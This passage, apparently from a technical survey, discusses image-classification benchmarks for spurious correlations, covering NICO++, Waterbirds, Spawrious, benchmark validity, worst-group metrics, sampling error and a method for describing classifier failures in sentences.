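*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* uses a fox-and-wolf version that is closer to the original purpose. The training photographs show both animals on grass, outdoors, on rock and in water, and the test photographs show them in autumn and in dim light. Foxes make up 63% of the grass pictures, and wolves make up 60% to 67% of the pictures in each of the other three contexts, all below the 70% that Yenamandra and colleagues treat as typical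 of a spurious context. A failure here may come from the new conditions instead of a learned shortcut, so a "NICO++ score" means little unless the reader knows how the images were sampled.

### Pasted backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto land and water scenes from another. Because they chose the background separately from the bird, they could set any correlation strength. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, for example, uses strengths of 95% and 100%, and at 100% the training set has no bias-conflicting images. Pasting also lets an experimenter change the background without changing the bird, which is impossible with NICO++ photographs.

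Pasting objects onto backgrounds makes a test less realistic and less varied. Waterbirds has two classes and one kind of cue, and a pasted bird may lack the shadows and reflections of a real scene. A pasted background also cannot reproduce a condition such as dim lighting.

Its validation set also makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that the spurious correlation does not hold there. The set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. A developer who tunes a model on these images learns about failures that a biased collection would hide. The biased NICO++ versions are more realistic in this respect, but their validation sets have very few conflicting images. In the 95% version, some groups contain only two images, so accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

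*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) argues that Waterbirds and CelebA had become too easy. A network trained to minimise the loss on its worst group had already reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds. The paper also cites evidence that balancing the classes alone removes most of the difficulty in both datasets. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds, and it suggests that class imbalance causes some of the errors that researchers attribute to the background.

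### Biases found in existing photographs

CelebA needs no pasting because its 162,770 training portraits are already biased. About 98% of the men are not blond. The correlation is one-sided, so Yenamandra and colleagues count only one bias-conflicting group, blond men, and none in the non-blond class. CelebA is therefore a useful check on methods that assume every class has a conflicting group.

A bias found in an existing dataset is realistic by definition, but an experimenter can only change its strength by discarding images. It may also be correlated with other cues. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, some of which probably differ between men and women. A classifier that fails on blond men may be using one of those attributes instead of anything people would call gender.

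MetaShift also consists of real photographs, grouped by what appears with the subject. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* uses a version in which the training cats appear with sofas (231 images) and beds (380), and the training dogs with benches (145) and bikes (367), so no training context contains both animals. The test images show 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves.

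A classifier that had learned "indoor furniture means cat" would probably label most of the test images as cats and be right on about 44% of them. The test has only one context, so researchers cannot calculate an accuracy gap from it. Other studies use the name MetaShift for a version that labels cats and dogs only as indoors or outdoors, so results reported under this name also need a description of the data.

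### Generated images

To build Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues generated 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six locations using Stable Diffusion v1.4, a program that makes images from text. They wrote the prompts by filling in a template with a breed, a location, a fur colour, a pose and a time of day. A second program then captioned each picture, and they kept only the pictures whose captions contained keywords such as "dog".

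An image generator can produce as many images of any combination of breed and background as an experimenter needs, and all classes can be the same size. But the quality check is weaker than that of NICO++, which used two annotators, because a caption with the word "dog" does not confirm that the animal is a corgi. The generator also learned from real photographs, so it may draw a breed slightly differently in snow than in a jungle.

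The simpler tests tie each breed to one background. In the version labelled hard, bulldogs mostly appear in a jungle, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in a desert. In one part of the training set, 97% of the dogs of each breed appear in that breed's usual background, and in the other part 87% do. The remaining dogs are on a beach, where all four breeds are equally common. Each of the other four backgrounds contains only one breed, so the correlation there is 100%, although the paper gives percentages of 97% and 87%. In the test images, every breed appears in another breed's usual background.

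The many-to-many tests tie pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, and labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the classifier must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A classifier that still used the background to pick the pair of breeds would be wrong every time, even if it could tell the two breeds in each pair apart.

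In 2023, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training had the following accuracy on these test images:

| Type of correlation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breed, one background | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Two breeds, two backgrounds | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

Standard training and five methods designed to make networks more robust all reached 98–99% accuracy on images with the same bias as the training set, but the best of the six reached only 68.9% on the hard many-to-many test. The errors fit the shortcut explanation. In the hard one-to-one test, the most common error was mistaking dachshunds for labradors, and the test dachshunds were in snow, the background that labradors had in the training set.

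The difficulty labels are only approximate. For standard training, the medium many-to-many test was harder than the hard one. Lynch and colleagues assigned the levels by how well a standard classifier performed, and they give no theoretical reason for the differences. They therefore chose the tests partly because standard training did poorly on them, which makes its low average of 70.2% less surprising.

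The ranking of methods also changed with the network. MMD-AAE, which penalises feature differences between training environments, had the best average with a ResNet-18 (71.9%). With the larger ResNet-50, it scored 70.2%, the same as standard training, while the best method averaged 77.5%.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Rankings change even more between datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods from SubpopBench, a library of benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on both datasets, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the methods had not reached a ceiling on either.

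Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training must fail on it, with clearly different accuracies in different groups.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- It must agree with benchmarks that measure something similar, and disagree with those that don't. They call this convergent validity.

The last condition requires a measure of similarity. They train the same network twice, once with standard training and once with a weight on each image that is inversely proportional to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. They then compare how well the two networks explain the true labels of the worst group:

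K = log [P(worst-group labels | images, reweighted network) ÷ P(worst-group labels | images, standard network)]

A high K indicates that the spurious correlation makes the task much harder, because discouraging the network from using it helps a lot. K depends on the network and on the same factors as the shortcuts in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Counting how often class and background occur together would not detect the effects of the noise.

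They then plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. A valid benchmark should agree less as the difference grows, so they used the steepness of the decline as the score for convergent validity. Waterbirds scored 0.41, CelebA 0.34 and MetaShift 0.15.

Three benchmarks failed at least one condition. ImageNetBG, a set of nine broad ImageNet classes, failed all three conditions. Under standard training, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across groups. But that version has no background labels, so its groups are the classes themselves, and the result is weak evidence about whether backgrounds cause errors. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, failed on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built the third benchmark, a set of animals and plants, as a control with no usable spurious correlation. It also failed on convergent validity,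 which supports their test.

Other parts of the test are less convincing. Waterbirds shares the top score with Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made by replacing the land and water backgrounds with rural and urban ones. The two have the same group sizes and the same K of 1.32, so their agreement probably raises both scores. The test scores benchmarks by their agreement with other benchmarks because there is no independent measure of which training methods work, so a group of benchmarks with the same defect could pass.

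NICO++ has a K of −0.47, the lowest of all, so the reweighted network explained the worst group less well than the standard one. Bell and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation is not a main source of difficulty in NICO++. This finding explains much of the disagreement with Waterbirds, but it applies to the SubpopBench version, which does not use the sampling of Yenamandra and colleagues. The versions that do use it would probably have a higher K, because K rises with the strength of the correlation. K can also be low because some groups are very small, in which case a network may memorise the heavily weighted images and gain nothing on new ones.

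Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and use the method that performs best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This improved worst-group accuracy on six of eight datasets, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, compared with using the method that has the best average over all benchmarks. On MetaShift it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The evidence for the advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that benchmarks disagree. Following the advice also requires group labels, which many practitioners lack.

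Researchers still use the benchmarks that Bell and colleagues criticized. In November 2025, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* used a set of "widely adopted benchmarks" that included Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and MultiNLI. Bell and colleagues had rejected MultiNLI as a test of spurious correlations. They had also argued that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its labels reduce gender to an annotator's choice between two categories. *CB-SLICE* still used CelebA in May 2026.

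## Measuring the failures when contexts are labelled

If every test image has a class label and a context label, measuring the failures is mostly counting. The experimenter trains a classifier on the biased set, tests it on a balanced set, and tabulates its accuracy for each combination of class and context. For the NICO++ versions by Yenamandra and colleagues, the table has 36 cells, each based on 50 images.

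Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap can all be computed from these cells. Recording which wrong class the classifier chose also helps explain its errors. If it labels most of its misclassified birds on rock as mammals, it is probably using the rock, whereas errors spread over all the other classes may just mean the birds are hard to see.

The images must not come from the classifier's training set. Yenamandra and colleagues found that a network with standard training had a gap of only 0.1 points on the training images of the 95% version.

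Papers use the same names for different metrics. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines "adjusted accuracy" as average accuracy on data with equally sized groups. In *ViG-Bias* (2024), a paper on finding biases with heat maps, "adjusted average accuracy" weights each group by its size in the training set, so the average reflects that set's bias. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses "accuracy gap" both for average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy and for the difference in accuracy between two test sets.

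None of these summaries measures precision, the share of images given a label that actually belong to that class. A classifier that predicts "bird" for ambiguous images does well in every bird cell, but many of the images it labels as birds are something else. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

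### What a flipped test adds

A flipped test set contains only bias-conflicting images, with each class shown in a context that belongs to another class. On these images, a shortcut can push accuracy below chance. In a balanced two-class test, a classifier that uses only the background scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. On the flipped images it scores 0%, while guessing still scores 50%. A score well below chance is strong evidence that something in the images is misleading the classifier, but a score above chance doesn't rule this out, as the cow-and-bird experiment showed.

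A flipped test exaggerates how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use, because every image in the test is unusual. For example, the invented classifier that used both the context and the object averaged 95.6% when one image in 20 was conflicting, but it would score only 50% on a flipped test. Even if one in five images in ordinary use were conflicting, it would score 88.4%. The flipped score is useful for diagnosis, but predicting accuracy in ordinary use requires an estimate of how often conflicting images will occur.

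### How the gap grows with correlation strength

Yenamandra and colleagues plotted a ResNet-50's validation accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting images, and the gap between the two was wider on the 95% version of NICO++ than on the 75% version. They published the curves without a table of values, so the curves show that the gap widens but not at what rate.

The validation sets share the training bias, so the estimate of the gap is least certain where the gap is widest. Csurka and colleagues count only 105 conflicting validation images in the 95% version, a third of them on rock. If accuracy on those images were 60%, its 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 percentage points either way. The balanced test set, with 1,500 conflicting images, would give a much better estimate.

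Class sizes, like the number of counterexamples, change with the correlation. The largest class has 2.9 times as many training images as the smallest in the 75% version and 3.8 times as many in the 95% version, and this greater imbalance could also widen the gap.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can grow for reasons other than bias in the training set. *ViG-Bias* tested CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, which can label a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a bird". CLIP's gap was 5.3 points at 75%, 6.3 at 90% and 9.1 at 95%. It wasn't trained on any of the three versions, so the bias in their training sets cannot have caused the increase. Some of the increase comes from the average, which gives more weight to aligned groups as the correlation strengthens. Worst-group accuracy also fell from 70.7% to 68.2%, probably because of differences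 in the images scored.

### Contexts that are hard for every model

CLIP's gap also suggests that some groups may be hard to classify whatever the training set. Images in dim light are a likely example, since dim light hides detail in every class. A low score for birds in dim light could mean that the classifier associates darkness with plants, or only that birds are hard to recognise in such light.

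A control model can separate these explanations. The experimenter trains the same network, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps, on a balanced set of the same size, then compares the two models cell by cell. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for three classes and three contexts, with 50 test images in each cell. Each cell gives the accuracy of the model trained on biased data, followed by the control's accuracy. The aligned cells are in bold.

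| | Rock | Grass | Dim lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | **96% / 90%** | 78% / 88% | 62% / 70% |
| Birds | 64% / 86% | **94% / 88%** | 60% / 68% |
| Plants | 70% / 88% | 76% / 90% | **92% / 70%** |

The biased model has an average accuracy of 76.9%, a worst-group accuracy of 60% and a gap of 25.7 points. The control has an average accuracy of 82.0%, a worst-group accuracy of 68% and a gap of 1.0 point. The difference in training data accounts for the 24.7 points between the two gaps.

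Birds in dim light are the worst group for both models. The biased model scores only 8 points below the control there, so most of the difficulty would remain after removing the bias. It does slightly better on birds on rock, at 64%, but this is 22 points below the control. A developer who looked only at the biased model's scores would therefore work on the wrong group first. The control also does poorly on plants in dim light, but the biased model scores 22 points higher because it uses darkness as a cue for plants.

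On NICO++, a control training set as large as the 90% version needs 228 images in each of the 36 groups. If the rarest group has fewer, the experimenter has to shrink both training sets, or the model trained on the control will have fewer images to learn from.

Balancing the data also adds examples of the rare combinations, which weakens the control. Birds on rock would go from 50 training images to 228, and some of the improvement could come from the extra images. A second control can test for this by keeping the 50 images of birds on rock, cutting mammals on rock to 50 as well, and replacing the removed images with mammals in other contexts. Rock is then rare but no longer predicts a class. If accuracy on birds on rock still improves, the correlation was causing errors.

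When balanced data are unavailable, giving more weight to rare groups is a rough substitute. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that standard training produced a worst-group error of 44% on Waterbirds and more than 50% on CelebA, while small networks trained with reweighted groups had worst-group errors of 26.6% and 25.6%. Much of the failure under standard training was therefore avoidable. The remaining error may overstate how hard those groups are, since a network trained on more examples of them might do better.

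### Why unequal classes confuse the comparison

Suppose a training set has four times as many mammals as plants, and the shape visible in one photograph is three times as likely for a plant as for a mammal. If the classes were equally common, the best guess would be "plant", at odds of 3 to 1. The imbalance changes the odds to 4 to 3 in favour of "mammal". The classifier therefore becomes less accurate on plants in every context, even if it ignores context.

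Yang, Zhang and colleagues split the probability of a class into factors for the object, the context and the class size. For two classes, their formula reduces to

odds of mammal over plant = object evidence × context evidence × (mammal images ÷ plant images)

The training counts of the 90% NICO++ version show how the last two factors interact. Rock appears in 96.5% of the mammal images and 6.7% of the plant images, so it favours "mammal" over "plant" by about 14 to 1. There are also 3.5 times as many mammal images as plant images, which raises the odds to 51 to 1. Dim light favours "plant" by about 182 to 1, but the larger number of mammal images reduces this to 51 to 1, so the two contexts are equally misleading overall.

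Giving each class equal total weight in training changes the bias. It removes the factor of 3.5 from both calculations, leaving 14 to 1 for rock and 182 to 1 for dim light. The weighted correlation strengths, which were both 91%, become about 80% for rock and 95% for dim light. Dim light would then look more harmful than rock, partly because of the reweighting.

A cleaner comparison uses the same group sizes in every class. In the 90% version, each class then has 616 aligned images and 12 images in each conflicting group. The correlation strength stays at 91%, but the training set shrinks from 8,209 images to 4,056.

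### Sampling error and the worst of 36 groups

A cell's accuracy is an estimate from a sample. For accuracy p on n independent images, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 60% on 50 images, the 95% confidence interval extends 13.6 points either way, from roughly 46% to 74%. Pooled measures are more precise. If a model scores 95% on the 300 aligned images and 70% on the 1,500 conflicting ones, the margin of error on the 25-point gap is only about 3.4 points. Waterbirds also allows more precise estimates, since it has 642 test images in a bias-conflicting group, which gives a margin of about 3.8 points at 60% accuracy.

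The worst cell has a further problem, which is that the experimenter picks it because it is low. Suppose a classifier is truly 80% accurate in all 36 groups. Some cells will still come out low by chance, and the lowest will average about 67% with 50 images per cell. Larger cells reduce both errors:

| Images per cell | 95% interval at 60% accuracy | Expected lowest of 36 cells, all truly 80% |
|---|---|---|
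| 50 | ±13.6 points | 67% |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 74% |
| 800 | ±3.4 points | 77% |

In the first row, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the lowest cell were 60% or below. Chance alone produces a cell that low in about 3% of such tables, and a lowest cell of 62% or below in about 9%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, study the same problem in a language model's errors, and their statistics also apply to images. They looked for question types with unusual error rates in one half of 160 questions, then remeasured those types in the other half. The three largest differences shrank from 67, 55 and 44 points to 48, 42 and 34, while three smaller ones grew. Selection therefore tends to inflate the largest estimates, but not every estimate.

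One existing test is easy to adapt to the accuracy table. The experimenter keeps each image's class and context labels fixed, shuffles the "right" and "wrong" marks among the images, and records the lowest accuracy in any cell. After thousands of shuffles, the real lowest accuracy counts as surprising if it is below 95% of the lowest accuracies from the shuffles. Shuffling only within each class prevents a class that is hard in every context from producing a surprising result. The experimenter should then measure the suspect group again on new photographs, because splitting the existing 50 would leave only 25 for each step.

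A small test that finds no failure is weak evidence that there is none. In simulations with 80 examples in each half, the main procedure of Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 9% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points before the procedure confirmed it 80% of the time.

Standard formulas give the number of images needed to compare two groups chosen in advance, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. If the groups' true accuracies are 60% and 80%, about 80 images per group are enough. Accuracies of 60% and 70% require about 350 per group, and 60% and 65% require nearly 1,500.

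Comparing a model with its control requires fewer images because both are tested on the same ones, and only the images on which they disagree matter. In the invented table, the control classifies 11 more of the 50 birds on rock correctly. If the control alone is right on 12 images and the biased model alone on one, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. For birds in dim light, the control classifies four more correctly. If the disagreements split nine to five, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time, so these images don't settle whether the 8-point difference is real.

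### Repeated training runs

More test images make the accuracy estimate for one trained network more precise, but training again with different random numbers produces a different network. *Change is Hard* reports averages over three runs. With standard training, worst-group accuracy on its version of NICO++ averaged 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With that spread, the average is uncertain by about 10 points either way after three runs, and by about 3 after ten. Extra runs don't correct for an unrepresentative set of test images, so a claim about a small difference needs both more runs and more test images.

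That version of NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes up to 360 groups, some of them probably tiny. Two training methods scored exactly 33.3% in the worst group, with no variation over three runs, and another scored exactly 25.0%. In a group of 12 images, these scores would mean that four and three images were classified correctly, while 33.3% is impossible in a group of 50. A worst-group score is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the size of the group.

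Worst-group accuracy also depends on the rule for choosing when to stop training. Across six datasets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no context labels. Such choices may explain why published results for standard training disagree. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is 41.1% in the 2019 results of Sagawa and colleagues, 45.7% in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* and 57.6% in *Change is Hard*. A new method that scores 55% would beat the first two baselines but not the third, so the baseline has to come from the same experiment.

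Repeated runs also help to distinguish a weak group from a few images misclassified by chance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compared independently trained models on five datasets. The exact ranking of risky images varied between models, but the groups it had identified as risky consistently contained more errors. An experimenter who trains several networks should therefore expect the same cells to have low accuracy each time, even if the misclassified photographs in them change.

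## Splitting each class into easy and hard images

A table of accuracies by class and context shows failures only in contexts that somebody has labelled. Without those labels, an experimenter can still find the bird photographs a classifier handles badly and look for what they have in common. Csurka and colleagues turned this search into a procedure that describes likely failures in short sentences, such as "birds in the water".

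The procedure requires a trained classifier, labelled images from outside its training set, a list of candidate sentences, and a joint image-text embedding. This embedding is a vector space in which an image lies close to a sentence that describes it. Csurka and colleagues used the one from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They used the NICO++ context labels only to write the candidate sentences and to check the results.

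### Setting the thresholds

For every held-out image of one class, the experimenter records p, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If m is the mean of these values, s is their standard deviation and a is a chosen width, then an image is

hard if p < m − a × s
easy if p > m + a × s

Images between the two thresholds are neutral and are not used in the rest of the procedure. Csurka and colleagues set the width to 0.2. If the bird images have a mean probability of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the thresholds are 0.56 and 0.68. An image with a probability of 0.41 is then hard, one with 0.60 is neutral, and one with 0.90 is easy.

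Csurka and colleagues print the same formula for both thresholds in the per-class split. This is probably a misprint, because they describe the rule for another dataset as plus or minus 0.2 standard deviations. Using the same threshold twice would remove the neutral band, making every image in it hard if the threshold were 0.68 or easy if it were 0.56.

This matters more when more images have middling scores. If the scores of the 300 birds in the balanced NICO++ test set followed a bell curve, about 126 would be hard, 126 easy and 48 neutral. With one threshold at 0.68, the hard subset would grow to 174 by taking in the neutral images, which are the least informative about what makes a bird hard. Real classifiers tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1, so the neutral band would probably contain fewer than 48 images.

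An image counts as hard relative to the rest of its class. A bird image with a probability of 0.55 falls below the lower threshold, yet the classifier labels it correctly, since no other class can have more than 0.45. In a class with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.03, even an image with a probability of 0.97 is hard. The procedure would still cluster and describe such images, although the classifier labels them correctly and confidently. An experimenter should therefore check the accuracy in each hard cluster before drawing conclusions from its description.

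### Why the split is made within a class

A context can raise a classifier's accuracy on one class and lower it on another. Swimwear often appears on beaches, so a classifier probably does well on swimwear there, but it may fail on cows. Suppose its accuracy is 95% on 100 beach pictures of swimwear and 45% on 100 beach pictures of cows, which averages to 70%. If its accuracy on the whole dataset is also 70%, the beach context does not look like a problem, although it is a serious one for cows.

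Csurka and colleagues use the beach example to explain why they analyse ImageNet one class at a time. They also point out that when classes are mixed, the easy images most similar to a hard cluster may differ from it in many ways. If the hard images show birds in water and the nearest easy ones show boats in water, comparing them reveals more about birds and boats than about water.

Splitting the whole set has the advantage of requiring no class labels. For this version, Csurka and colleagues score each image by the entropy of the classifier's output:

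H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes and low when it puts nearly all of it on one, whether or not that class is the right one.

Splitting images by entropy can miss shortcuts, because a shortcut can produce confident errors. For example, a six-class classifier might give a bird on grass a probability of 0.97 for "bird" and a bird on rock 0.97 for "mammal", with the remaining 0.03 spread evenly over the other classes in each case. Both outputs have an entropy of 0.18, so both images count as easy. A bird in fog that gets 0.50 for "bird" and 0.10 for each other class has an entropy of 1.50, so it counts as hard even though the classifier labels it correctly. The probability of the true class is 0.97 for the bird on grass, 0.006 for the bird on rock and 0.50 for the bird in fog. Splitting by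 this probability instead, with thresholds of 0.56 and 0.68, puts the bird on rock in the hard subset.

Csurka and colleagues tested different ways of splitting images on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, using a model that labels every pixel. They split the images by entropy and then by two scores that use the true labels. Under their main selection rule, 24% of the chosen sentences described real failures when the split used entropy, compared with 67% when it used the overlap between predicted and true regions. Splitting by the share of correctly labelled pixels gave 24% again. True labels therefore help only if the score built from them captures the failures of interest.

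For ImageNet, Csurka and colleagues added false positives to the hard subset of each class. The easy images are those that the model labels correctly. The hard images include false negatives, which belong to the class but get another label, and false positives, which belong to another class but get this label. Adding false positives captures precision errors, which a split by true class leaves out, but it also makes the descriptions harder to interpret. If a hard cluster for one kind of snake yields "an image of a water snake", the reader has to know which class is under analysis to tell whether the model fails to recognize water snakes or labels other images as water snakes.

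On a dataset with a spurious correlation, the two kinds of error would also tend to have different backgrounds. In the NICO++ versions where birds are correlated with grass, the missed birds would mostly be in other settings, such as in water or on rock, while the false positives would mostly be other objects on grass. A single description of both would be useless, so this variant depends on the clustering to separate them.

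### Matching hard clusters with easy ones

Images in a class can be hard for different reasons, so Csurka and colleagues group similar ones. They embed all the images with OpenCLIP and cluster the hard and easy subsets separately. Each image starts in its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. They stop at five hard and five easy clusters per class, or 15 of each for a large mixed set. Each cluster's prototype is the average of its image vectors.

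They then pair each hard prototype with the easy prototype most similar to it. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This is meant to find easy images that share most of their content with the hard ones, so that the remaining differences are likely to be relevant. For a hard cluster of geese on a lake, a good partner would be a cluster of geese on grass. Such a partner may not exist. If the classifier also fails on geese on grass, the nearest easy cluster may show a different bird.

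Five is a convenient number of hard clusters for NICO++ because each class has one usual context and five others. In the best case, each cluster corresponds to one bias-conflicting group. Someone who doesn't know the contexts can't choose the number this way.

The experiments on NICO++ also used the balanced test set, which has 250 bias-conflicting images of each class. The biased validation set of the 95% version has only 17 such images of birds, too few for five clusters to separate reliably. The procedure doesn't require context labels, but it needs enough images from the contexts where the classifier fails.

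### Four rules for choosing sentences

Each candidate sentence has a similarity to the hard prototype, h, and to its easy partner, e. Csurka and colleagues compare four ways of choosing K sentences from these two numbers:

- TopS takes the K sentences with the highest h and makes no use of the easy cluster.
- SetDiff discards every sentence whose e is above a threshold τ, then takes the K with the highest h from the rest.
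- PDiff takes the K sentences with the largest difference h − e.
- FPDiff keeps only sentences whose h is above τ, then takes the K with the largest h − e.

They use three sentences per cluster and set τ to 0.25, above the average cosine similarity of about 0.17 between their sentences and images. These similarities are low because CLIP-like models place images and text in somewhat separate regions of the space.

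The invented numbers below show how the rules differ. The hard cluster contains birds in water, its partner contains birds on grass, and K is 2.

| Sentence | Similarity to hard cluster (h) | Similarity to easy cluster (e) | Difference | Rules that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goose | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.03 | TopS, FPDiff |
| A bird | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | TopS |
| A bird in the water | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | SetDiff, PDiff, FPDiff |
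| A photo taken outdoors | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 | SetDiff |
| A boat in the water | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | PDiff |

TopS describes the hard cluster accurately but does not explain why it is hard. PDiff ranks "a boat in the water" first because water separates the two clusters, although neither contains boats. FPDiff excludes that sentence because its similarity to the hard cluster is too low. SetDiff has a sharp cutoff at τ, so it keeps "a photo taken outdoors" at 0.24 but would have removed it at 0.26.

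Up to some rescaling, PDiff takes the vector from the easy prototype to the hard one and looks for sentences that point in the same direction. Domino, an earlier method for grouping failures, does something similar but starts the vector at the average of the whole class.

The final output is the combined list of sentences from all hard clusters. A sentence that several clusters share appears once.

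### Scoring the descriptions

To compare the rules, Csurka and colleagues first had to decide which sentences describe real failures. They count a sentence if the model's average performance on the images it describes is more than β below its average on the whole set, where β is 0.2 standard deviations of the per-image performance. For example, if a classifier gets 70% of the birds right, the standard deviation is about 46 percentage points and β is about 9, so a sentence counts if accuracy on its images is below about 61%.

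The hardness ratio is the share of the sentences chosen for a cluster that meet this condition. The coverage ratio is the share of the cluster's images that a chosen sentence describes correctly, averaged over the chosen sentences. Suppose a hard cluster has 40 images and a rule chooses three sentences for it. "A bird in the water" is true of 30 images, "a goose" of 12 and "a bird on rock" of 4. If accuracy is 48% on all birds in water, 66% on all geese and 55% on all birds on rock, the hardness ratio is two thirds. The coverage ratio is the average of 75%, 30% and 10%, or 38%. Both ratios are then averaged over all hard clusters.

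The other two measures compare the complete output R with the complete set S* of sentences that describe real failures:

true positive rate = |R ∩ S*| ÷ |S*|
Jaccard index = |R ∩ S*| ÷ |R ∪ S*|

If 12 sentences describe real failures and a rule returns 8 of them plus 3 wrong ones, the true positive rate is 8/12, or 67%. The Jaccard index is 8/15, or 53%, because its denominator also includes the 3 wrong sentences.

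The true positive rate and the Jaccard index depend heavily on how the sentence list is written, so scores from different lists are not comparable. On WildDash 2, another set of driving scenes, Csurka and colleagues replaced their own 148 sentences with 1,016 from the language model GPT-3.5. The hardness ratio of FPDiff rose from 71% to 78%, but its true positive rate fell from 48% to 7%. The longer list has many sentences saying that a picture shows a night scene, and a rule that returns three sentences per cluster can't return them all.

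Small samples add noise to S* itself. For example, the NICO++ list includes the sentence "a photo of a cactus in the water". The balanced test set has 50 plants in water, so if its three kinds of plant were equally common, this sentence would describe about 17 images. If the classifier's true accuracy on cacti in water were 70%, equal to its overall average, it would still score below the 61% cut-off on about 22% of samples of that size, and the sentence would then count as a real failure.

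### What the procedure found on NICO++

The list for NICO++ had 130 sentences combining the six classes, the six contexts and narrower categories such as geese and trains. In a ResNet-50 trained on the version labelled 85%, Csurka and colleagues found failures on birds and plants in water, and on landways on rock and in dim light. All four combinations are rare in the training data, but measuring how much of the failure in dim light comes from the bias would require a control model.

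The sentences vary in quality. For one hard cluster in the whole-set split, FPDiff chose "train in the rocks", "bus in the rocks" and "train in the grass", a clear and believable description. For another it chose "sailboat in the water", "sailboat" and "birds in the water". A reader without the training counts could easily conclude that the classifier fails on sailboats, but it probably does well on them because boats are usually in water in the training set. FPDiff likely chose the boat sentences because the classifier and the embedding both represent birds floating on a lake somewhat like boats.

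The scores below, all percentages, are for the version with a 95% bias, which is least affected by the doubts about the published splits.

| Split | Rule | Hardness ratio | Coverage | True positive rate | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set, by entropy | TopS | 29 | 37 | 29 | 18 |
| | SetDiff | 40 | 30 | 39 | 28 |
| | PDiff | 51 | 7 | 47 | 33 |
| | FPDiff | 47 | 21 | 45 | 29 |
| Per class, by probability | TopS | 47 | 43 | 82 | 37 |
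| | SetDiff | 45 | 31 | 70 | 26 |
| | PDiff | 39 | 27 | 67 | 23 |
| | FPDiff | 47 | 34 | 79 | 34 |

Csurka and colleagues reasonably conclude that FPDiff is the best or nearly the best rule on NICO++ by the three measures that concern failures. In the whole-set split labelled 85%, it leads on all three, with a hardness ratio of 42%, a true positive rate of 56% and a Jaccard index of 34%. PDiff does slightly better in the whole-set split labelled 95%, but its sentences are true of only 7% of the images in their clusters, so they hardly describe the clusters.

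The case for contrasting hard clusters with easy ones is weaker in the per-class split. At 95%, TopS ties with FPDiff on the hardness ratio and is slightly ahead on everything else. At 85%, TopS is a little behind, with a hardness ratio of 43% against 47% for FPDiff. Contrast makes a clear difference only at 75%, where the ratios are 24% for TopS and 32% for FPDiff. A plausible reason is that a strong bias makes nearly every hard image of a class bias-conflicting, so any accurate sentence that mentions the context describes a failure, and the easy cluster adds nothing. With a weaker bias, the hard subset is more mixed, so an accurate description is less likely to describe the failure.

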